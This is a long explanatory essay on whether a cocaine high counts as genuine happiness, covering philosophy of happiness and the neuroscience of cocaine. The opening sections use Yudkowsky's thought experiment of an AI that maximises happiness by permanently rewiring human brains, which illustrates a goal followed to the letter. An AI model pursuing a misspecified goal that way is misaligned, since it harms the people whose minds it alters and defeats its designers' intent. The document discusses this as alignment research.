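# Does happiness produced by drugs such as cocaine count as genuine happiness?

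## What is being asked, and where does the question come from?

Cocaine is a stimulant that produces a short, intensely pleasant high. People disagree about whether someone in that state is happy. Some count the pleasure as happiness, while others say the feeling is artificial and genuine happiness must have another source. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about how pleasure relates to happiness. Drugs are a hard case because they can produce pleasure without the friends, successes or good news that usually bring it.

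The question in its present form comes from an argument about artificial intelligence. On 30 August 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of advanced AI, published *Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness*, an essay about plans to build a very capable machine and have it make people happy. "Friendliness" is his word for an AI reliably doing good by people. The essay follows up his earlier *Magical Categories*, in which he criticized Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal for machines that learn from smiles and other signs of happiness.

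Yudkowsky brings up cocaine after granting the planners, for the sake of argument, that the machine has somehow acquired exactly the human concept of happiness and pursues it competently. He then asks whether every act that increases total happiness is right. One way to increase it greatly would be to permanently rewire every human brain for maximum happiness. He expects someone to object that this is not real happiness. In reply, he warns of the "No True Scotsman" fallacy and asks whether the objector would have counted what cocaine users feel as happiness if the subject had come up on some other occasion.

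He does not answer his own question. One reader asked in the comments whether he thought cocaine happiness was clearly happiness or clearly not. His argument doesn't depend on the answer, because he is challenging the objector's consistency.

### The No True Scotsman charge

The British philosopher Antony Flew named the fallacy after a story of his own, which Fallacy Files' *The No-True-Scotsman Fallacy* reprints. A patriotic Scotsman reads in his Sunday paper about a sex maniac in Sidcup, in England, and declares that no Scot would do such a thing. The following Sunday, the same paper reports something worse from Aberdeen, in Scotland. He now says that no *true* Scotsman would do such a thing. The Aberdeen report refuted his first claim, but no report could refute the new one, because he has begun to use "true Scotsman" to mean only Scots who wouldn't do such things.

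According to Fallacy Files, the No True Scotsman move makes a claim true but uninformative, since "all true swans are white" then means no more than "all white swans are white". Palomar College's *No True Scotsman* locates the error in the arguer's simply decreeing that the counterexample does not count. An example from the literature on drinking is closer to the present subject. According to the handbook of Alcoholics Anonymous, no real alcoholic ever regains control. A man who drank ruinously for years and then learned to stop at two glasses would seem to refute this, but on the handbook's usage his recovery proves that he never was a real alcoholic. Nobody could then be sure of the diagnosis during a drinker's lifetime, because he might still regain control.

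In the 2008 exchange, the rewired brains are a counterexample to the claim that more happiness is always better, just as the man from Aberdeen is the counterexample in the "no true Scotsman" story. Replying "That's not real happiness" protects the claim, but perhaps only by letting "real happiness" mean happiness of a kind the speaker approves of. Yudkowsky concludes that people who keep narrowing the word in this way end up using "happiness" to mean "good".

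Cocaine serves as a control case here because someone who mentions it in a conversation about nightlife has no theory to protect and no reason to narrow the meaning of "happiness". If he says then that cocaine makes people happy for an hour, he cannot later use the artificial cause of rewired people's feelings as his only reason to deny that they are happy. He can still object to the rewiring on other grounds, such as that happiness is not all that matters. Another commenter on the essay, who had tried cocaine once, called the euphoria "not real happiness" because they knew a drug had caused it. If they had been given the drug secretly at a proud or tender moment, they would probably have taken the feeling for real happiness. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how people can refuse to call a feeling happiness because they know its cause, even when the feeling itself is the same.

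The charge has limits, because an exclusion made in response to a counterexample may still be correct, although its timing is evidence about the speaker's motives. Suppose someone says that all fish breathe through gills, hears about whales, and answers that whales are not truly fish. The exchange has the same form as Flew's story, but the answer is right, because zoologists have independent reasons for classing whales as mammals. Anderson (2017), in *Is Flew's No True Scotsman Fallacy a true fallacy?*, argues that context can explain why the move is sometimes legitimate, and counts dialogues about classification and definition among the relevant contexts. A dispute over what counts as happiness is at least partly a dialogue of this kind.

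The objector therefore needs a ground that he could have stated beforehand and would apply to other cases. Such grounds exist. In 1996 the philosopher L. W. Sumner proposed that a person's good consists in "authentic" happiness, meaning happiness that is informed and autonomous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011), this requirement answers worries about people whom illusion or oppression has made content, so Sumner did not invent it for an argument about AI. But his requirement concerns what is good for people. He can allow that deceived and oppressed people are happy, so his theory doesn't directly support someone who denies that they are.

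The parallel between cocaine and rewiring is also imperfect. A person might consistently argue that a cocaine high is too brief to be happiness, but that objection would not apply to a machine that makes the feeling permanent. The reason someone gives for their answer about cocaine therefore matters more than the answer itself.

### Value specification

This matters outside debate because people sometimes have to write the goal down. Value specification is the work of stating, or otherwise conveying to an AI system, what it should bring about. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates specification, which defines the behaviour people want from a system, from validation, which checks that the definition meets the needs of the user, the developer or society. It warns that even with only one person, whose preferences are fixed and clear, a slight misstatement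 can lead to unacceptable results if the system follows it rigidly to the letter.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) lists several ways developers can convey a goal: reward functions (which score what a system does), utility functions (which rank outcomes), written principles, and representations of preference learned from human data. The word "happiness" might appear in a written principle, or the system might learn something like it from people's reactions without anyone writing it down. Either way, it is unclear whether a drug high counts. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) observes that human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many edge cases implicit. Cocaine is one of these edge cases, because a person who says "make people happy" is seldom thinking of it and may have no settled view until somebody asks.

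Arbital's *Value identification problem* describes the task of specifying to an advanced AI which outcomes are valuable and which are not, and gives the happiness maximiser as an example. In *Happiness maximizer*, Yudkowsky describes how arguments about this example tend to go. The proposer first suggests smiling faces as the goal, then retreats to pleasure, then to happiness, then to "true happiness", and finally to "do what I mean". With each step, it becomes harder to say "just", as in "just make people happy". The appeal to genuine happiness is the last step before the proposer stops describing the goal and asks the machine to work it out.

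The idea of aiming AI at happiness is still current. The AI Safety Book's *Happiness*, a textbook section, opens with the question of whether we should have AIs make people happy, then discusses the difficulties of building a general-purpose function to score effects on human well-being. Anyone building such a function would have to decide how to score a cocaine high. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes the normative problem of deciding what the target should be from the epistemic problem of finding out what people want and what effects actions will have. A good survey could establish whether people call a drug high happiness, but not whether an AI's goal ought to reward one.

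### Four questions in one word

Fallacy Files lists "true", "real" and "genuine" as warning signs in front of a noun. In front of "happiness" the word "genuine" is slippery for a further reason, which is that it runs together four questions:

- Is the high really pleasant?
- Is the person happy, in the psychological sense in which someone might instead be depressed or anxious?
- Is the state good for the person?
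- Should a goal that says "happiness" count it as success?

A man whose business has failed and whose wife has left him takes cocaine at a party, and for a while he feels superb. The pleasure is real in that he isn't faking it. But is he happy? A friend who has sat with him all month might say that he is wretched and is having a good hour. One could still reasonably say that the hour is a little good for him, since he would otherwise have spent it staring at the wall, and then subtract any harm it does him over the following days.

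Suppose the man's town employs an official to raise its residents' happiness. She might agree that his hour on Friday was pleasant, and even that it did him some slight good, but still leave it out of her annual report, because an office that takes credit for such hours has a reason to produce more of them. So whether the high should count toward the goal of raising happiness depends partly on what people, or machines, will do once it counts, and a correct theory of happiness alone would not settle the question.

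The example also shows why "it's not genuine" is so persuasive. The listener takes it to mean whichever of the four denials seems most plausible, usually that the drug is bad for the man, and then accepts the other three as well.

### Two senses of "happiness"

Part of the confusion arises because philosophers use "happiness" both for a state of mind and for a life that goes well for the person living it, which is usually called well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the state of mind to depression or tranquillity. You can say that someone is in this state without approving of it, so a scholar can believe without contradiction that only ignoramuses are happy. Saying that a life goes well for someone, however, is a value judgement. Two historians might agree on every fact about Genghis Khan, including his moods, and still disagree about whether he had a happy life, because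 one thinks that getting what you want is what benefits a person and the other thinks that a life of evildoing is impoverished however successful it is.

A person can be happy without doing well, even when no drug is involved. The encyclopedia gives the example of Ned, a happy man whose wife and friends secretly hate him. When we learn this, we can still think he was happy, but we no longer conclude that he was doing well.

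Two people can therefore argue about whether a cocaine user is happy without disagreeing, because one means his mood and the other means the state of his life. The encyclopedia likens such quarrels to complaining that an economist's book on banks leaves out rivers. Grammar helps somewhat in telling the senses apart. "Being happy" usually suggests a state of mind, whereas "a happy life" and "happiness" often refer to how a life is going, as Jefferson's "pursuit of happiness" probably did. "Make everyone happy" thus tends to suggest improving people's moods and "promote human happiness" improving their lives, though a person drafting a goal might treat them as the same instruction. The cocaine high has a fair claim to count under the first wording, at least while it lasts, but it needs an argument to count under the second.

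The objector of 2008 therefore has a better defence than Yudkowsky's question implies. If he meant well-being all along, he was using an established sense of "happiness" and did not redefine the word when the rewired brains came up. But he then has to explain what well-being is, as does anyone who writes that sense of the word into a goal.

Philosophers offer three main families of account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes their common subject as what is ultimately good *for* a person, as opposed to what is useful for getting something else or morally admirable. Hedonism about well-being holds that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it, so that the pleasure of a high is good in itself and only its costs in pain and lost pleasure can tell against it. Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what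 he or she wants, so that the value of the high depends on whether its user wants it and on which of the user's conflicting wants carry weight. Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, benefit people and that their doing so does not reduce to pleasure or to satisfied desire, so that a life of highs might be poor however much its owner enjoyed and wanted it. (The Aristotelian ideal of *eudaimonia*, or living well, usually goes in this last group.)

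The division goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In a passage that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes and then criticises, Parfit says that on hedonistic theories the best thing for someone is "what would make his life happiest". Even there, a reader who did not already equate happiness with pleasure could take "happiest" in several ways.

Theories of well-being can agree that something was good for a person but disagree about why. A hedonist might say a pleasant evening was good for someone because it was pleasant, while a desire theorist might say it was good because the person wanted it. This difference matters little for most pleasures, since people tend to want what they enjoy, but it matters much more for a drug that users keep wanting after they have largely stopped enjoying it.

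## What does cocaine do to feeling and to wanting?

Pleasure and desire depend on partly separate processes in the brain, and cocaine affects both. People who are addicted to cocaine often keep taking it despite great harm to themselves, but we can't safely infer from this that they enjoy it enormously, or that they stopped enjoying it long ago and now only crave it.

### How cocaine produces a high

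Nerve cells communicate by releasing chemical messengers, such as dopamine, into the narrow gap between one cell and the next. Normally a protein on the releasing cell, the dopamine transporter, ends the dopamine signal by pumping the dopamine back in. Cocaine attaches to the transporter and blocks it, so dopamine builds up in the gap and keeps acting on the receiving cell. Cocaine also blocks the transporters for two other messengers, serotonin and noradrenaline.

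The high begins within seconds of smoking or injecting cocaine and within a few minutes of snorting it, and it rarely lasts an hour. Smoking and injecting produce more intense euphoria, which Psychiatric Times, a trade publication, attributes to the drug binding more quickly to the dopamine transporter.

The evidence for this mechanism came mostly from animals until 1997, when Nora Volkow of Brookhaven National Laboratory and her colleagues tested it in people. They injected 17 current users with cocaine, scanned their brains with positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks a radioactive tracer in the body, and asked them what they felt. According to *Scientists Identify Brain Mechanisms of Cocaine's Euphoric Effects* (1997), the announcement by the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, commonly used doses blocked about 60 to 77 percent of the transporters. The intensity and duration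 of the high correlated with the amount of cocaine at the transporters, and the drug had to block at least 47 percent of them before the volunteers noticed its effects.

*Relationship between cocaine-induced subjective effects and dopamine transporter occupancy*, a conference abstract from the same laboratory, reports results for 18 users. Cocaine blocked 40 percent of the transporters at 0.05 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, 48 percent at 0.1, 60 percent at 0.3 and 73 percent at 0.6, so a twelvefold increase in dose less than doubled the blockade. The abstract gives a threshold of 60 percent for a significant rise in ratings of "high". The 47 percent threshold was for noticing any effect at all, so the two figures may be compatible.

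A threshold would help explain why the high ends while cocaine is still in the brain, since the feeling would stop once blockade fell below about half. Tolerance, a weaker response to the same dose, probably contributes too. Ward, Haney and colleagues (1997), in *Binge cocaine self-administration by humans*, note that people develop tolerance to the felt effects of injected cocaine within a single session of repeated doses, and that it diminishes within three hours of the session's end. Someone who takes a third and fourth dose in the same session to get the first high back is therefore likely to be disappointed.

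The speed at which dopamine rises matters as well as the amount. Methylphenidate, a medicine for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, blocks the same transporter as cocaine. In *Time-varying SUVr reflects the dynamics of dopamine increases during methylphenidate challenges*, researchers gave the drug to 20 healthy people both by mouth and by injection. In the striatum, a region deep in the brain that is important for movement and motivation, dopamine rose significantly faster after the injection, and a faster rise went with a more intense high. The slower rise from tablets may be why people can take them every day without feeling euphoric.

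Judging by what people report, the pleasure of the high is real. In *PET study of competition between intravenous cocaine and raclopride at dopamine receptors*, all 11 users who received 48 milligrams by injection, a typical street dose, described stimulation and euphoria. In the Brookhaven work, ratings rose with the amount of drug at the transporters, which expectation alone would not easily explain. Not everyone enjoys stimulants, though. In *Individual differences in the reinforcing and subjective effects of amphetamine and diazepam* (1986), people who chose amphetamine, another stimulant, over a placebo reported euphoria, while those who preferred the placebo reported only increased anxiety and depression. Cocaine studies recruit people who already use the drug, so they probably miss many who tried it once and disliked it.

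It is less certain that dopamine makes the high pleasant. A larger dose of cocaine also blocks more serotonin and noradrenaline transporters, so the correlation Volkow's group found cannot show which messenger is responsible. The other two seem to play some part. *Serotonergic mechanisms of cocaine effects in humans* (1995) reports that 12 subjects gave their cocaine high lower ratings after being depleted of tryptophan, from which the body makes serotonin. *Noradrenergic α1 Receptor Antagonist Treatment Attenuates Positive Subjective Effects of Cocaine* reports that a drug that blocks one type of noradrenaline receptor reduced people's ratings of how much they liked and desired cocaine after a 20-milligram dose. The evidence of an effect at 40 milligrams was weaker.

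### Liking and wanting

In the 1980s most researchers believed that dopamine produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, believed it too. Their review *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024) describes the experiments that changed their minds. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do, so an experimenter can judge how much a rat likes a taste separately from how hard it works to get it. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the striatum of some rats. The animals no longer ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they still licked their lips as usual when someone put a sweet solution into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly, but they showed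 no more pleasure in eating it.

Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine is necessary for wanting a reward but not for liking it, which means getting pleasure from the reward when it arrives. They put "wanting" in quotation marks because they mean a kind of motivation, also called incentive salience, that makes a reward or its cues catch a person's attention and draw them towards it. This differs from wanting in the everyday sense of judging that something is worth having. A man who has sincerely decided to give up cocaine may feel a strong pull when he sees a friend roll up a banknote, even if he doesn't expect to enjoy the drug much. Robinson and Berridge think the pull can also operate without a person being aware of it.

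Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge published their incentive-sensitisation theory of addiction in 1993. It builds on the observation that some effects of a drug grow with repeated use, which is called sensitisation and is the opposite of tolerance. According to the theory, repeated, intermittent drug use sensitises the dopamine system of susceptible people, so that it reacts more strongly to the drug and to cues associated with it. This change lasts for months or years after they stop using the drug. If dopamine drives "wanting" but not liking, these people will want the drug more and more whether or not they enjoy it more. The theory was meant to explain facts that older accounts, based on pleasure and avoiding withdrawal, explained poorly. People become addicted to cocaine although it causes only weak withdrawal, and many relapse long after withdrawal is over.

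Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine cells, provides some of the best human evidence. Robinson and Berridge report that patients give normal ratings of liking for sweets and milkshakes, even when they are apathetic about getting them. Up to 45 percent of patients treated with drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. Some patients also take far more than their prescribed dose of L-dopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, although they do not necessarily like it more than other patients do.

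Researchers have completely separated wanting from liking in rats. They stimulated the amygdala, a brain region that can activate the dopamine system's motivational circuits, whenever a rat met a rod that gave mildly painful shocks. Normal rats avoid the rod after one or two shocks. The stimulated rats kept returning to touch it, and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although the stimulation did not make the shocks pleasant. Robinson and Berridge suggest that a few extreme cases of human addiction may resemble this.

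### Tests with cocaine and morphine

If dopamine drives wanting but not liking, then lowering a cocaine user's dopamine should reduce craving but not the high. *Cocaine Craving, Euphoria, and Self-Administration* (Leyton, Casey and colleagues, 2005) tested this with eight users who were not dependent on cocaine. Before some sessions, participants swallowed an amino acid mixture without phenylalanine and tyrosine, which the body needs to make dopamine and noradrenaline. Before others, they swallowed a balanced mixture. They then snorted cocaine at three doses. After the depleting mixture, they felt less craving in response to both cocaine cues and the drug itself, but their euphoria did not decrease.

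Two details fit the theory less well. The participants took as much cocaine as before, though we might expect people who want a drug less to take less of it. But the cocaine was freely available, so the experiment did not test how hard they would have worked to get it. In some sessions the researchers also added L-dopa to the depleting mixture. This should have restored both dopamine and craving, but craving still fell. They suggest that L-dopa may have briefly reduced the firing of dopamine cells. They call their results preliminary, and a study of eight people could easily miss a moderate drop in euphoria.

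An earlier experiment provides weak evidence of such a drop. In *Effect of alpha-methyl-para-tyrosine on response to cocaine challenge* (1997), 10 users took either a placebo or a drug that interferes with the production of dopamine and noradrenaline, and then snorted cocaine. Their high tended to be weaker after the active drug, but the difference might have been due to chance. Even a clear difference would not have shown that dopamine was responsible, because the drug also lowers noradrenaline. There is therefore still little direct evidence that the pleasure of cocaine does not depend on dopamine, and much of the case for that claim relies on studies of rats and of rewards other than cocaine.

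Other experiments come closer to showing desire without pleasure in people. Robinson and Berridge describe one by Marian Fischman and a colleague, in which cocaine users could press one button for an infusion of cocaine and another for saline. They do not give the number of participants. On one day the cocaine dose was so low that the users reported no pleasure or arousal and said both buttons delivered only saline. They still pressed the cocaine button more often, though according to Fischman they often insisted they had been trying both equally.

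Lamb, Preston and colleagues (1991), in *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, found much the same with morphine in five people who had previously injected heroin. Participants had to press a lever 3,000 times for each injection. They did not keep this up for a placebo, but four of the five kept it up for 3.75 milligrams of morphine, even though the effects they reported did not differ from the placebo's. All five worked for the larger doses, but they consistently reported liking the drug only at the largest, 30 milligrams. Cocaine produced a similar pattern in *Intranasal cocaine functions as reinforcer on a progressive ratio schedule in humans*. When the alternative was 25 cents, participants worked harder for cocaine than for a placebo, although their ratings of how the two felt did not differ significantly.

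These people may have wanted the drug without getting any pleasure from it, or they may have felt pleasure too slight to detect. With only a handful of participants, a real difference can fail to reach statistical significance, and someone might have felt a lift too faint to report on a rating scale but strong enough to affect a choice. The cocaine users said that both buttons were worthless, which is some evidence against undetected pleasure, but they were also mistaken about which button they had been pressing.

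Desire for small doses may also be fairly weak. In *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers* (Heishman, Schuh and Schuster, 2000), five men could work for either morphine or money. When the researchers raised the pay from one dollar to two for each completed block of work, the men worked less for the smallest dose that had previously kept them working, but not for the largest. A desire that an extra dollar can overcome is much weaker than the craving that leads people to lose their jobs and marriages. The best evidence still suggests that in such craving, wanting grows out of proportion to pleasure, not that pleasure is absent.

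### After the high

As a cocaine high fades, many users become tired, irritable and low, and want more of the drug. Users call this the crash or the comedown. Such after-effects are central to an older theory of addiction, the opponent-process theory, which holds that a drug first produces a pleasant reaction and then an unpleasant one that restores balance. With repeated use, the unpleasant reaction becomes stronger and lasts longer, so the user gets less pleasure from each dose and feels worse between doses. Eventually, according to the theory, people take the drug mainly to stop feeling bad.

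Cocaine fits this theory less well than heroin does. In a study cited by Robinson and Berridge, people who stopped using high doses of cocaine had modest, fairly short-lived symptoms and no lasting mood disturbance over 28 days. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs to escape distress, but they point out that many relapses happen without distress and that cravings for cocaine can be stronger after a month of abstinence than in the first few days.

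Researchers disagree about whether long-term users enjoy the drug less than they did at first. Volkow and two colleagues argued in 2016 that addicted people no longer feel as much euphoria because their brains release less dopamine in response to the drug. Scans lend this some support. *Kappa-Opioid Receptor Signaling in the Striatum as a Potential Modulator of Dopamine* cites six imaging studies, all of which found that tracer binding to D2 dopamine receptors in the striatum was about 15 to 20 percent lower in cocaine users than in comparable people. Volkow's group also found, in a second experiment described in the 1997 announcement, that methylphenidate produced a smaller dopamine response in the striatum in dependent cocaine users than in non-users.

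Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use may cause the loss of receptors, in which case the loss would not explain why people became addicted. They add that a laboratory contains few of the cues that normally accompany drug use. When researchers let users prepare cocaine in their usual way, with their usual equipment, dopamine responses to the drug increased. If dopamine doesn't produce the pleasure of the high, a smaller dopamine response is no evidence that users enjoy the drug less.

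Users' own reports are more direct evidence, and Robinson and Berridge find little in them to show that liking usually declines. They cite a study that followed drinkers for ten years. Those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it "remained high and stable". Robinson and Berridge suspect that some people with addictions enjoy their drug as much as ever, others enjoy it slightly less, and only a few get no significant pleasure from it. People who are addicted to cocaine but don't enjoy it at all are therefore probably less common than popular accounts suggest.

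Researchers know much less about how cocaine users feel over months and years. Many people who use drugs never become addicted, and Robinson and Berridge note that many of those who misuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties. *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in "Liking" and "Wanting" of Potentially Problematic Behaviors and Substance Uses* says that recreational drug use raises no serious concerns for the vast majority, but that addictions lower subjective well-being, meaning people's own assessment of how they feel and how their lives are going. That claim does not separate cocaine from other addictions, such as alcohol or gambling. Lower average well-being among addicted people also would not show what caused it. Unhappy people may be more likely to become addicted, and addiction brings illness, unemployment and family conflict,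 which could make someone miserable even if each high were as pleasant as the first.

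## Is a cocaine high happiness in the psychological sense?

Philosophers have three main theories of happiness in the psychological sense (as a state of mind). Under hedonism about happiness, being happy is having more pleasant than unpleasant experience. Under life satisfaction theory, it is having a favourable attitude to one's life as a whole. Under emotional state theory, it is being in a good overall emotional condition. Whether a cocaine high counts as happiness depends on the theory and, under each theory, on the period a speaker has in mind.

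We can return to the man whose business has failed and whose wife has left him, and call him Martin. On Friday night he takes cocaine at a party and feels superb for half an hour. On Saturday morning he is tired and irritable. He does the same most Fridays for a year.

In *Happiness and desire satisfaction*, Heathwood separates three things we might mean by calling someone happy. Occurrent happiness is happiness at a moment, such as feeling happy or being in high spirits. Predominant happiness is having a good deal more occurrent happiness than unhappiness over some period. We ask about it when we meet an old friend after several years and say "So, are you happy?" Dispositional happiness is a tendency to feel happy, so a woman who has been miserable since a run of bad luck may still be a happy person in this sense.

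Occurrent happiness can be very short. Heathwood cites John Peck, a former marine who lost all four limbs to a bomb and later heard that he might receive arm transplants. Peck wrote that he was happy for a minute, until he realised that someone else had died. It would be odd to tell him that he wasn't happy because a minute is too short. So the fact that a cocaine high is short is no reason to deny that Martin is happy at eleven on Friday night, though it is a good reason to doubt that he is happy this year.

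### Hedonism and the sum over time

Fred Feldman, an American philosopher, has worked out hedonism about happiness in most detail. According to his definition, which Skidelsky, in *Happiness, Pleasure and Belief*, quotes and criticises, people are happy at a moment if they are then taking more pleasure than displeasure in things. Happiness over an interval is the integral of happiness at the moments within it. If *h(t)* is a person's level of happiness at time *t*, negative when displeasure is greater, then happiness between times *a* and *b* is

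*H* = ∫ₐᵇ *h(t)* dt.

When pleasure stays at steady levels, you calculate the total by multiplying each level by the hours it lasts and adding the results. The formula doesn't include the cause of a pleasure, so a cocaine high counts at its full intensity.

Suppose Martin's high reaches +8 and lasts half an hour, and his comedown then stays at −3 for three hours. His neighbour spends the same three and a half hours on a walk, which she enjoys at a steady +2.

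| Evening | First half-hour | Next three hours | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | +8 × 0.5 = +4 | −3 × 3 = −9 | −5 |
| Cocaine with no comedown | +8 × 0.5 = +4 | 0 × 3 = 0 | +4 |
| Walk | +2 × 0.5 = +1 | +2 × 3 = +6 | +7 |

Fifteen minutes into the evening, Martin is four times as happy as his neighbour, but over the whole evening he is unhappy on balance and she is happy. Both statements are true on Feldman's definition, so one hedonist can say that Martin is happy at that moment without contradicting another who says that he had an unhappy night. Even without a comedown, the high would produce less total happiness than the walk because it is so short.

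The result depends on the figures chosen. With the same comedown, a high of +18 would bring Martin's evening to zero, and a high of +32 would equal the walk. There is no agreed way to set such a scale, and a user who says that nothing else in life comes close to the high may mean something like +32. The example illustrates how a hedonist should reason about cocaine, but it can't establish that cocaine makes people unhappy.

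In 1789 Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, listed seven dimensions for assessing a pleasure or pain: intensity, duration, certainty, propinquity (how soon it comes), fecundity, purity and extent (how many people it affects). A pleasure's fecundity is the chance that it will lead to further pleasures, and its purity is the chance that it will not lead to pains. Cocaine does well on intensity and propinquity and badly on duration and purity, while a walk may have some fecundity if it helps the walker to sleep.

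Bentham added that fecundity and purity are, strictly speaking, properties of the act that produces the pleasure, and hardly of the pleasure itself. The comedown is therefore a reason not to take cocaine, but it doesn't make the half-hour before it any less pleasant. A hedonist who calls cocaine a poor way to become happy still can't use the comedown to deny that the high is happiness while it lasts.

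More strangely, hedonism can count someone as happy over a year even if he is wretched for most of every day. Suppose Martin's ordinary waking life is at −1 for sixteen hours a day, and he finds a drug that gives him the same high with no comedown and no tolerance. One dose a week would raise his weekly total from −112 to about −107, leaving him deeply unhappy. Four doses a day would give him +16 from two hours of euphoria and −14 from the other fourteen hours, so his daily total would be +2 and hedonism would count him as happy.

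A hedonist might reply that happiness takes more than a bare surplus of pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some researchers require a ratio of positive to negative feeling above three to one for what they call flourishing, though the evidence for any particular ratio is highly controversial. Martin would need nine doses a day to meet that standard, so it makes the odd verdict harder to reach but does not rule it out.

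Skidelsky gives an example that doesn't involve drugs. A single man in his thirties has no direction in life and feels depressed whenever he thinks about it, so he keeps himself busy with fine wine, extreme sports and casual affairs. Skidelsky says the man isn't happy, even though he mostly enjoys himself. He contrasts him with a couple struggling with triplets, who have few pleasures but love their children, have hope for the future and are happy. Feldman could answer that the man's low moments are worse than he admits, or that the parents enjoy more than they notice. These replies may be right about some people, but it is hard to believe they are right about everyone whose life fits either description.

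### Life satisfaction

According to *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, researchers usually measure life satisfaction by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives nowadays, on a scale from 0 to 10. Martin might say 9 at the height of the party, 2 on Saturday morning and 4 over lunch the following Wednesday.

According to the life satisfaction theory, the pleasure of a cocaine high does not in itself make the user happy. A user who feels marvellous but would say that his life is a wreck does not count as happy. The theory can also count a suffering artist as happy if she feels miserable but wholeheartedly affirms her life. The high makes Martin happy only if it gives him a favourable attitude to his life, so the difficulty is how to interpret his nine.

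Martin's authority over his own life does not settle whether the nine should stand, because he has the same authority on Wednesday as on Friday, and his judgments on the two days disagree. The working paper traces the appeal of life satisfaction theories of well-being to the idea that nobody can overrule a person about his own life, and quotes L. W. Sumner's demand that the subject's own point of view be authoritative. The paper also describes a "Reformed Hedonist", who was very satisfied with his hard-partying student days but concludes in old age that his life was going badly then. He may be right about his well-being, but his later verdict cannot change how he felt about his life at twenty, so it does not show that he was unhappy then in the psychological sense.

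A better reason for discounting the nine is that life satisfaction is a standing attitude. Haybron (2022), in *Happiness and the Metaphysics of Affect*, points out that people seldom think about their lives as a whole. If being satisfied meant judging their lives favourably at that moment, most people would rarely be happy or unhappy. Life satisfaction must therefore be largely a disposition to make such judgements. Martin's answer at the party is one piece of evidence about his attitude, and a rather poor one because the drug prompted it.

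Life satisfaction theorists have to make the same allowance in cases that don't involve drugs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research suggesting that people often judge their life satisfaction on the spot, and that the weather or finding a dime can sway their judgement. Researchers still dispute how much this matters. Someone who discounts the effect of the dime should also discount the effect of cocaine, and Martin's score of two on Saturday morning, because a comedown is also a passing influence.

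The drug could raise Martin's answer in two ways. It might make him believe that his business will recover and his wife will come back, in which case he is mistaken. Or he might see his situation accurately and, for the moment, think it good enough. The encyclopedia's discussion suggests that this second judgement need not be an error, because people's values leave open how good a life must be to be satisfactory. Someone might be satisfied with life after a funeral and dissatisfied after a school reunion without being wrong either time. If Martin rates his life a nine for this second reason, the only objection is that the rating doesn't last. If a drug made him see his life accurately and feel content with it every day for a year, he would be happy on this theory.

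### Haybron's argument that many pleasures are too shallow

The American philosopher Daniel Haybron is the main defender of the emotional state theory. In *Happiness and pleasure* (2001), he argues that hedonism counts too much as happiness, because many pleasures play no part in making a person happy. Heathwood quotes examples from Haybron's later book, including eating crackers, scratching an itch and enjoying a cheeseburger, which Haybron says gives him pleasure but plainly makes him no happier.

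Haybron thinks these pleasures lack depth. They pass through consciousness and do not "get to us". He doesn't think they are just too weak to notice, since an orgasm can be intensely pleasant and still leave someone unmoved, as in anonymous or solitary sex. He also doesn't think the trouble is that each pleasure is brief, since a whole pattern of them over time seems not to matter either.

Feldman replies that a fleeting pleasure brings a fleeting increase in happiness. If we learn that an unhappy grandmother once enjoyed a cracker, we won't revise our view of her life, but we might say she was slightly happier while eating it. Heathwood adds that those who share Haybron's intuition may have the wrong question in mind. A cracker doesn't make anyone a happier *person*, but hedonists need only claim that it makes someone happier at the time.

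This reply works better for the pleasure of eating a cracker than for intense pleasures, because a large increase in happiness ought to be easy to notice. For several weeks, Heathwood had bursts of very intense head pain a few times a day, each lasting three or four seconds. He had to stop whatever he was doing, but he does not believe he was unhappy during them. He agrees with Haybron about the cracker, though somewhat reluctantly, since things would have been simpler for his own theory if Feldman were right.

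Haybron has a second objection, which would apply even if every pleasure were deep. He compares happiness to health, which depends largely on how the body is disposed to work, so a stubbed toe hardly counts as a decline in health. Similarly, a car can be in excellent condition if its engine knocks once because of bad fuel, but not if the engine tends to knock. Haybron calls such states functional conditions. A happy person is, among other things, disposed to respond well to what happens and to take annoyances calmly. Pleasures are events, and Haybron thinks defining happiness as a series of events is a category mistake.

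Haybron's theory has two main ingredients, central affective states and mood propensities. Central states are roughly moods and emotions, and they change how a person responds to whatever comes next. Peripheral states, such as the pleasure of eating potato chips, come and go without doing so. Only central states count toward a person's emotional condition, though Haybron leaves open whether the two kinds differ only in degree. Mood propensities are how readily someone falls into a good or bad mood, even when they are not in one now.

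### Is euphoria shallow?

Haybron's test is whether a state alters a person's mood. A cocaine high seems to meet it, even though the high is intense and brief like an orgasm, which his argument excludes. At the party Martin is talkative and sure of himself, and he laughs at a remark that would have hurt him on Thursday. Haybron divides emotional condition into endorsement (joy or sadness), engagement (such as vitality or absorption) and attunement (such as tranquillity and confidence). Martin has plenty of joy, vitality and confidence, though probably little tranquillity. The bodily rush that follows an injection may be a mere sensation, but the elated mood is not shallow in Haybron's sense.

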